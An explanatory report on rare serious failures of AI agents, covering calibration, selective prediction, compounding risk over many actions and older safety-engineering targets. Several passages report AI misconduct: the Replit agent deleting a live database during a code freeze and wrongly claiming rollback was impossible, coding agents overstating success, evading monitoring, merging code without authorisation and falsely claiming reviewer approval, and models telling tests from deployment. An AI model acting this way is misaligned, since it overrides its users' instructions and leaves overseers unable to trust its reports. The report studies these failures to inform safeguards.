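# Rare but serious failures in probabilistic AI systems, and the guarantees that address them

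## What is a rare, serious failure, and how rare must it be?

A probabilistic system produces its output for a given input by sampling or estimation, so it is correct only with some probability. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, for example, compute a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draw one at random. In most uses an occasional error does little damage, because a person reads the output and discards what is wrong. There is no such check when the output takes effect directly, as when an AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act) sends money, changes a database or issues a prescription. Whoever runs such an agent needs to know how often it fails badly. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and process control have asked the same question about their own machines for decades, and much of the vocabulary for describing such failures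 comes from them.

An agent might pay a company's invoices by reading each one, finding the supplier's bank account and sending the money, with nobody checking the payment first. If it is right 99.99% of the time and makes a million payments over a few years, about 100 of them will be wrong. Suppose 95 of those are nuisances, such as a missing reference number or a payment that goes out a day late, while the other five each send a large sum to an account from which it can't be recovered. The arithmetic would be the same for an agent that issues prescriptions, where the nuisances might include a wrong pack size and the serious failures a tenfold overdose.

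A payment of this kind is a high-stakes action, meaning one whose failure causes large or irreversible harm. Its failure probability is the chance that one action, drawn from the conditions of actual use, fails in the specified serious way. For the invoice agent, this failure is the irrecoverable loss of a large sum, so the failure probability is five in a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, although the overall error rate is 10⁻⁴. Well-calibrated confidence scores, which match how often the agent is right, would not help much here, because the agent can have them and still send the five payments.

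It is debatable whether such a number means anything for an AI agent. Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition assumes an agreed meaning of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and they argue that language-model agents currently lack all three. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, and it may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. This objection is strong for a general-purpose assistant but weaker for the invoice agent, because its operator can define what counts as a lost payment and record the invoices that arrive.

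### Severity, and a documented case

Accuracy figures don't show how severe an agent's failures are. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this with two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. They therefore score safety separately, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They keep this out of their overall reliability score because an average would give too high a score to an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. In their customer-service tests, where agents handled refunds and airline bookings, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and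 severe violations were rare.

One case study in their appendix is a July 2025 incident at Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and posting about it daily. He had declared a freeze on all changes, with a standing instruction that there were to be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduced, writing, "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

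The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback would not work in his situation, but he then recovered the database by hand. If he had believed the agent, this second wrong output would have made a reversible loss permanent. Press accounts also quote the agent as explaining that it had "panicked", but the model produced that explanation on request after the event, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong.

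Rabanser and colleagues hold that tests of error severity and of rephrased instructions could have exposed the weakness before release. That may be true if the weakness was common, but their own protocol runs 26 customer-service tasks five times each under baseline conditions, and 130 runs would very probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000. The incident doesn't yield a failure probability either, because that would require a count of all the comparable actions that went well. Masad's remedies are more instructive. Nolan lists them as automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These remedies restrict what a wrong action can reach without making the model more accurate.

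### Random and systematic error

The same failure probability can arise in two quite different ways. Write P(x) for the share of input x in actual use, and q(x) for the chance that the agent fails seriously when it receives x. The failure probability is then the average

p = Σ P(x) q(x), summed over all inputs x.

With random error, q(x) is small but above zero for a great many inputs. Any invoice might go wrong, and the same invoice would probably go through correctly on another run. With systematic error, q(x) is 1 for a few inputs and 0 for the rest. For example, some invoices might show two account numbers because the supplier has changed banks, and the agent always pays into the old one. If one invoice in 200,000 is of this type, the failure probability is again 5 × 10⁻⁶. Real agents make both kinds of error. A second run can catch a random error but will repeat a systematic one. Once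 somebody finds a systematic error, however, an engineer can fix it or screen it out.

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses the same request on the other two. They measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p̂ for each task, and averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04, while one that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, although both are 60% accurate. They tested 15 models and found only modest consistency, even with the sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of text is) set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Small differences in how the servers order and round their arithmetic changed outcomes.

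The measure works well for agents that fail often, but it is much less useful at the low failure rates that matter for high-stakes actions. An agent that fails at random on one run in 10,000 scores 0.9996, and one whose errors are entirely systematic scores 1.0. No practical number of repeated runs would distinguish them by that score.

Systematic error also makes an agent vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the cases its developers tested it on and the cases it handles in use. Suppose a large supplier changes banks, and invoices with two account numbers rise from one in 200,000 to one in 2,000. The agent has not changed, and q(x) is the same for every invoice, but the failure probability has risen a hundredfold, and a million payments now contain about 500 serious losses instead of five. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),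 it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, in which case the test itself can cause a shift.

### Numerical targets in older safety engineering

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which gives guidance on the systems of large passenger aircraft, lowers the permitted probability of a failure by a factor of a hundred with each step up in severity. A "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur with an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" failure, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹ or less for a catastrophic one, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. The scale that Rabanser and colleagues use for AI agents is far less steep, weighting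 the gravest violation only four times as heavily as a minor one.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the figure of 10⁻⁹ is derived. The objective is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that rate equally among them gives each 10⁻⁹ per hour.

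The FAA treats these values as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. By analogy, the invoice agent's design would fail this rule even at 99.9999% accuracy, because one wrong model output is enough to lose the money.

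Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment. It grades safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The unit for each level's failure limit depends on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Rarely needed: probability of failure each time | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
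|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The grade depends on which column applies. An agent that is wrong once in 10,000 actions seems to belong at SIL 3, but only in the column for functions that act rarely. The invoice agent works all day, so the hourly column applies. At one payment a minute, its five serious failures per million payments come to 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 30 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest grade.

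A second reason not to apply these figures directly to AI is that design mistakes in software are systematic rather than random. The related standard for machinery shares the hourly bands for SIL 1 to 3 and, according to Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's guide to it, applies them to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out or a sensor breaking. IEC 61508 deals with systematic mistakes mainly by recommending stricter development practices at higher levels, but what those practices achieve is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still had no agreement on how dependable a system is when its makers have followed the practices for a particular level.

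Littlewood and Strigini also report the most demanding figures from nuclear power. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, meaning each time it has to act. The proposed UK EPR, a later design, required 10⁻⁹. They found this hundredfold tightening discouraging, because the ability to show before operation that a system meets such figures had not kept pace. If nobody can show that a system meets its target, they argue, society may decide to accept a less stringent one, which is openly a social and political choice about acceptable risk.

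### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of that choice for systems it classes as high-risk, but sets no numerical threshold. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and providers must declare the accuracy level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. The provider therefore has to choose the threshold, and the Act does not specify whether one serious failure in a thousand or one in a billion is appropriate. Technical standards may eventually narrow the range for particular products.

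These duties do not yet apply. The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Stand-alone systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Paying invoices is not in itself a listed use, so the duties would probably not cover the agent in the example. Software that prescribes drugs would probably count as a medical device, so the 2028 date would apply.

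### Four kinds of guarantee

Because the law sets no number, the operator of a high-stakes agent has to decide what to promise and how to support it. A guarantee consists of a claim about failures, the assumptions under which the claim holds, and the confidence in it. The claim "The agent loses at most one payment in 100,000" becomes a guarantee when the operator adds, for instance, that next year's invoices will resemble the tested ones and that the confidence is 95%. Littlewood and Strigini insist on stating the confidence, because some doubt about the evidence and the reasoning always remains.

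For the invoice agent, an operator could derive a bound from past invoices, have a second model read each invoice independently, cap total daily payments, or prove that the payment software pays only approved accounts. The operator has a reason to combine these measures because they depend on different assumptions. The FAA likewise considers a single fail-safe technique "seldom adequate".

| Kind of guarantee | What it claims | What it assumes |
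|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The failure probability or average loss stays below a chosen level | Cases in use resemble the test cases |
| Redundancy | A wrong action takes effect only if several components fail together | The components seldom share a flaw |
| Design limits | A wrong action can cause only a limited amount of harm | The limits hold whatever the model outputs, and small harms do not add up to a large one |
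| Proof | The system, or a model of it, meets its specification in every case covered | The specification captures the harm that matters, and the model matches the real system |

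## Why does a well-calibrated confidence score still allow serious errors?

If the operator of the invoice agent knew which five payments in a million would go badly wrong, it could stop them. The nearest practical substitute is a confidence score, a system's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. The operator could let the agent pay every invoice with a high enough score and send the rest to a clerk. For this to work, the scores have to match how often the agent is right.

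That property is called calibration. A system is calibrated if, among all the outputs to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value p that the system uses.

The idea comes from weather forecasting, where rain should follow about 30% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance of it. Real systems miss the condition by some amount. Researchers usually summarise the miss as the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

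ECE = E | P(correct | confidence) − confidence |.

To estimate expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts test outputs into bins by confidence score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct outputs there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of zero.

### What calibration is good for

Calibration helps anyone who has to act on a score. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would take the umbrella whenever it was at least 10%. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold, even if the forecast is far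 from the best possible one.

They prove this for every decision, whatever the payoffs. Let σ be any rule that turns a score into an action, and let u be the payoff, which depends on the action and the outcome. If the scores are calibrated, then treating each score as the true probability and choosing the best action for it achieves

max over σ of E[ u(σ(score), outcome) ].

In the proof, a decision rule based only on the score must treat all cases with score p alike. Because the scores are calibrated, the event happens in a fraction p of those cases, so the best action for the group is the one that would be best if the probability were p. Conversely, if trusting the scores is optimal for every possible decision, the scores must be calibrated.

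Taking calibrated scores at face value therefore gives the highest expected payoff of any decision rule that uses only the score. Someone who knows more about the individual case may do much better.

### The cost-ratio rule and a worked example

Suppose a correct action earns G, a failed one loses L, and holding back earns and loses nothing. If the error probability is e, the expected payoff from acting is

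(1 − e)G − eL,

which is positive when e < G/(G + L). When the loss is far larger than the gain, this threshold is almost exactly G/L. The rule is therefore to act if the error probability is below the gain divided by the loss. With a calibrated score p, the error probability is 1 − p.

Suppose a million actions each have a confidence score of 99.99%. Unknown to the operator, 990,000 of them carry no risk, while each of the other 10,000 has a 1% chance of failing. On average 100 will fail, which is 0.01% of the million, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If each correct action earns $200 and each error costs $1 million, acting is profitable on average when the error probability is below 200/1,000,200, or about 0.02%. The score puts that probability at 0.01%, so the operator should act every time.

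A sharper score would be 100% for the safe actions and 99% for the risky ones. It would also be calibrated, but the 1% error probability for the risky actions is 50 times the threshold, so the operator would hold back those 10,000 cases.

| | Same score for every action | Sharper score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores given | 99.99% | 100% or 99% |
| Actions taken | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| Expected errors | 100 | 0 |
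| Expected net payoff | $99.98 million | $198 million |
| Mean squared error of the score | 0.0000999 | 0.0000990 |

The operator with the uniform score applies the rule correctly, since acting on every case is better than acting on none. But the score lacks sharpness, the degree to which a score separates safe cases from risky ones. In an extreme example from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), a classifier that outputs 50% for every picture in a collection of half dogs and half cats is perfectly calibrated but of little use.

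Researchers often report a score's mean squared error alongside its calibration, because mean squared error also rewards sharpness. But when errors are very rare, a sharper score changes it little. In the example, the sharper score is worth $98 million more, but its mean squared error is only 1% lower, because that measure doesn't account for an error costing 5,000 times what a success earns.

Recalibration would not help the operator either. All million actions have the same score, so recalibration would give them all the same corrected score. To identify the risky payments, the operator needs new information, such as whether the supplier's account number has changed since the last invoice. Holding back a risky payment saves about $9,800 on average, which would pay for a very careful human check.

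### Small errors near the top of the scale

The example assumed perfect calibration. Suppose instead that the agent assigns 99.99% confidence to each of a million actions, but the true probability that each is correct is 99.9%. The ECE is only 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points, which most evaluations would count as excellent. But there will be about 1,000 errors instead of the 100 that the score implies. The true error probability of 0.1% is five times the threshold, so the operator should not act at all, and it loses about $800 million by trusting the score. If only some of the agent's actions have the inflated score, they add even less to the ECE.

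Hu and Wu (2024) explain in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* how such a loss can occur despite a small ECE. They define the Calibration Decision Loss as the most anyone could lose by trusting the scores instead of first correcting them, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is at most twice the ECE. For other decisions, the bound grows in proportion to the range of payoffs. Here the range is $1,000,200, so an ECE of 0.0009 allows a loss of up to $1,800 per action, and the operator loses about $800.

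A large calibration error can also be harmless. In one of Hu and Wu's examples, half the forecasts give a 40% chance of rain when the true frequency is 20%, and the other half give 60% when the true frequency is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, which is poor. Yet a person who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would make the same choices with the true probabilities, and so loses nothing. Miscalibration does harm when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. For high-stakes actions, that threshold is so close to 100% that a tiny overstatement can be enough to cause a wrong decision.

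Estimates of the ECE also tend to be too low, because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low within the same bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can never make the calibration error look larger than it is. They tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, after recalibrating its scores with a common method. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. The problem is worse for a very reliable agent. With ten bins of equal width, every score from 90% to 100% goes into the same bin, so the evaluation cannot distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%.

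### Subgroups and changing conditions

Calibration is an average over all the cases that receive a given score, so a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for a particular kind of case. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a neural network to predict cardiovascular disease from 70,000 patient records. After standard recalibration, its expected calibration error was 0.74%, and a plot of confidence against accuracy looked nearly perfect. But when they sorted the patients by age, the model was underconfident by more than five percentage points for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. In a second test, a recalibrated model that predicted income from census records was miscalibrated by up to 23 percentage points at some ages.

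With two possible answers, a model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of exactly zero and still have confidence scores that are wrong by 25 percentage points on average when cases are grouped by another variable.

Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups as well as overall. It would expose the problem in the worked example if the 10,000 risky actions formed one of the groups. But someone has to define the groups and have enough labelled data for each. In the previous section's example, one in 200,000 invoices has two account numbers, so a million labelled invoices would contain about five of them.

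Engineers can search for such cases instead of waiting for them. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, did this for image classifiers that they had first recalibrated. Among images with similar confidence scores, they picked those where an unusually small change to the pixels changed the classifier's answer. People who checked these images found more errors than the scores implied. Because the search selects suspicious images, its results can't prove that a classifier is overconfident overall, but they can help an engineer find a systematic error that random checks would probably miss.

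Distribution shift can also spoil calibration. If the share of risky actions among the million rises from 1% to 10%, the agent still gives every action 99.99%, but 1,000 of them now fail and the operator again loses $800 million. The sharper score would stay calibrated under this shift. It still gives 99% to the risky actions, now 100,000 of them, so the operator would hold them back and earn $180 million on the rest. But it too would lose calibration if the risk within each group changed, for instance if fraudsters learned to imitate the invoices that the agent rates as safe.

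### Confident answers that are wrong

In selective prediction, a system acts only when its confidence score passes a threshold. The two basic measures are coverage, the share of cases on which the system acts, and the error rate among those cases. An operator hopes that lowering coverage will reduce the error rate as far as necessary.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that an entropy score alone may not be enough to decide safely which questions a model should answer. They tested four small language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on general-knowledge and medical questions. For one of their scores, semantic entropy, they sampled several answers to the same question, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they were spread. If the answers disagree, the model is probably guessing. For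 each target error rate, they chose the loosest threshold that met the target on one set of questions, then tested it on another.

An entropy-based score fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. For Qwen3 4B, a substantial fraction of the general-knowledge questions had almost zero entropy, and the model answered some of these correctly and others incorrectly. Lowering the threshold cannot separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones, because both already have nearly the best possible score. Phillips and colleagues call the result a risk floor. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, no entropy-based score could bring the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Thresholds chosen to meet strict error targets produced error rates well above those targets.

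These are systematic errors, which repeated sampling does not reveal. Phillips and colleagues got better results by adding a second signal, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer would be correct. The two signals were only moderately correlated, and combining them lowered the floor in most tests, though not reliably on the hardest medical questions. The researchers studied small models and short answers, and they caution that larger models may fail differently. Their strict targets were error rates of 5% to 15%, hundreds of times higher than the 0.02% that the invoice operator needs.

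A threshold can also be impossible to meet for a purely arithmetical reason. If a system is correct on a fraction p of cases and answers a fraction c of them, its accuracy on the answered cases cannot exceed

min(1, p/c),

because a score can only select among the correct answers that exist. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, applied this limit to the diagnosis of rare diseases. They gave language models the recorded symptoms of 2,000 patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. For ultra-rare diseases, those affecting fewer than ten people in a million, eight small models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of cases. Even if such a model endorsed only its most confident tenth, and chose that tenth perfectly, it could be right at most 46% of the time. In practice the models were also badly overconfident on these diseases. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro,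 was right in 22.4% of the cases it completed, high enough that the limit no longer rules out an accurate tenth.

A simple program that compares symptoms with catalogued disease profiles did better than the small models on the ultra-rare cases. Its results also show how much sharpness matters when the answers stay the same. The program's most confident tenth of answers was correct 45.8% of the time when answers were ranked by its raw top score, and 81.0% when they were ranked by the gap between its first and second choices. The absolute figures are uncertain because the same curators worked on both the patient records and the disease profiles. Jiang and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell which ranking will be better from unlabelled scores alone, so an operator has to check against known answers.

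When one threshold was used for patients with rarer and less rare diseases alike, 71% of the diagnoses marked as reliable were correct, so about three in ten patients who received such a diagnosis would be misdiagnosed. Most of the wrong diagnoses pointed to the right gene, but even these can lead to wrong advice about the risk to relatives.

Holding back also has drawbacks. None of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded symptoms received an endorsed diagnosis, although the program was almost as accurate for them as for patients with eight to eleven. People at their first appointment would benefit least, because their records are usually thin.

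### Ruinous failures and cautious scores

The cost-ratio rule maximises the average payoff, which is a sensible aim for an operator that can absorb its losses. A small firm that starts with no reserves and takes the same actions that each earn $200, with the same 0.01% chance of a $1 million error, expects to gain about $100 per action. But it needs 5,000 successful actions to save enough to pay for one error, and the chance of an error before then is 39%. Such an error would bankrupt the firm, so it would miss the later gains that make the average attractive.

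For some harms, such as a patient's death, no value of L would be acceptable to everyone. As L grows, the highest acceptable chance of error, G/(G + L), falls towards zero, and in the limit only a score of 100% would justify acting. The FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic avoids this problem because it does not depend on averages.

A more modest response is to make the scores deliberately low. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024), in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, observe that overconfidence usually does more harm than underconfidence. In their example, a self-driving car chooses its speed according to how sure it is that the road is clear. They model the choice as a risk level ξ, which gains ξ if the road is clear and loses ξ to some power if it is not. If the power is 2 and the true probability of a clear road is 99%, the best risk level is 49.5, with an expected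 payoff of 24.5. A car that estimates the probability at 98.5% chooses a lower level and still has an expected payoff of 21.7. A car that estimates it at 99.5% chooses about twice the best level and has a small expected loss.

Their method replaces each score with a lower bound on the true probability. It takes the labelled cases with scores at or just below the one in question, counts how many were correct, and calculates the lowest probability statistically compatible with that count. For example, 999 correct out of 1,000 gives a bound of about 99.3% at 99% confidence. The method leaves out cases with higher scores because they are presumably correct more often and would raise the bound.

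The method was tested on simulated data because nobody knows the true probabilities for real data. Its cautious scores were too high in 0.0067% of checks, while those from isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, were too high in 49%. Isotonic regression aims to be accurate on average, so its scores should be too high about half the time. This shows that ordinary calibration gives no protection against overconfidence in any particular score.

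The method gives only partial protection. In the tested version, each bound uses at most 2,000 cases, so even if every case succeeds, the score is only 99.78%. The invoice operator needs 99.98%, so it would never act. The method also assumes that the original scores rank cases correctly, and it can't separate safe from risky cases that have the same score. If all million actions in the worked example score 99.99%, a cautious version gives them all the same, slightly lower score.

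### Must a calibrated language model make errors?

Some research suggests that calibration itself causes errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. It considers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

Some true facts of this kind never appear in the training text. A classic result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the share of such unseen facts among future ones at roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. A model that matches the statistics of its training text must therefore give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It has no means of telling which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability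 goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually negligible. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model that generates lunch reports will make up about half of them.

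*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". The proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a response as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, apart from correction terms for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid to invalid responses. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong before any further training.

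Both proofs of this result assume that the training text contains no errors, though errors would probably make matters worse. The original version has no prompts and assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. It also has no notion of truth independent of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia (*Innovation*, 2026). The bound is also a poor predictor of actual error rates. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tried to fit it to real models and found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type and size of model and with the data.

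The most important condition in these proofs is that the model is calibrated in a different sense from the one defined at the start of this section. The text it generates must contain statements of a given likelihood as often as the training text does. Under the earlier definition, outputs with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time, and a system can meet that standard perfectly and make no errors, provided it declines to answer when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Later training can reduce hallucinations, but it also moves the model's output away from the statistics of its training text.

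The proofs also don't cover every kind of error. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear many times in its training data, about arithmetic, or about information in a document it has just received. An invoice agent that copies the account number from the invoice is using this last kind of information, so if it pays the wrong account, the error has some other cause. Checking the number against the invoice could catch some of these errors.

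Abstention reduces errors in practice but doesn't eliminate them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. It made about a third as many errors for almost the same number of correct answers. Still, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so it often answered when it should have abstained.

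Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way developers test their models. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. This is the cost-ratio rule with a gain of one point and a loss of t/(1 − t) points. The strictest threshold they suggest is 90%, with a penalty of 9 points. For the $200 actions with $1 million errors, the threshold would be 99.98% and the penalty 5,000 points.

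## How does use at scale make rare failures likely?

An error probability below 0.02% was low enough, under the cost-ratio rule, for the operator to let an action go ahead. That is a small risk for one action, but an agent that works all day takes a great many of them. If each action fails seriously with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. If the actions are also independent, so that one failure makes no other failure more or less likely, then all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

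1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p when p is small. The expected number of failures is np. With p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10⁶, np equals 1, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The chance of no failures is about 37%, the chance of exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

It is tempting to use np itself as the chance of a failure. That is nearly right only when np is small:

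| Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

The invoice agent has a rate of five serious failures per million payments, so a million payments put it in the last row. After about 139,000 payments, there is an even chance that it has lost a large sum. To reduce that chance to 1% over a million payments, the operator would need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per payment, 500 times lower than the agent's.

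The formula also holds for systematic errors, as long as the inputs that trigger them arrive independently. If one invoice in 200,000 shows two account numbers and such invoices arrive at random, the losses follow the table. If a single supplier sends one every week, the losses no longer follow it.

Coding agents already misbehave far more often than this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At 2% per session, a team that runs 100 independent sessions has an 87% chance of at least one severe case of a given kind.

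### Compounding over the steps of a long task

The same arithmetic applies within a single task. If a task takes 1,000 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it gets all of them right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To succeed on 90% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but agents can often notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose the agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do damage. The chance that the task succeeds is then

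(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With an error rate of e = 0.1% per step and 1,000 steps, repairing half the errors raises the success rate from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. Good recovery can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate. Recovery doesn't help when a step takes effect at once and can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudster's account.

Agents recover from mistakes much better when they receive an explicit error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error, but struggled with long chains of work when no error message prompted them. Agents also recover less often as their workload grows. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents that failed a goal had three further checks in which to correct it. They succeeded 84% of the time at one workload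 and 70% when the workload was about 16 times larger.

The figures are much lower for silent mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through workflows of more than 60 steps. High-level mistakes, such as losing track of what had already been done, spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. When six models continued from their own faulty runs without a hint, they caught the problem in only 20% to 38% of cases. Paying the wrong account is usually a silent mistake, because the bank's software accepts the payment just as it would a correct one.

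Agents may also fail to act on the warnings they get. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In a separate case they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The 95 runs can't be used to estimate r, because the sample excludes every run in which a repair worked.

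The formula also assumes that the error rate is constant throughout a task, and researchers disagree about whether it is. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then halves with every additional "half-life" of task length. On this model, an agent that completes half of all 100-hour tasks would reach 99.99% success only on tasks of about 52 seconds. That is a long extrapolation, since Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had too little data to measure confidently even the task length for 95% success. They found that the length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the length for 50%, whereas a constant failure rate predicts about three times.

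Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half 0.01%. The average risk at the first step is about 0.5%. By step 300 nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving runs is about 0.06%, even though the risk per step in each task has not changed.

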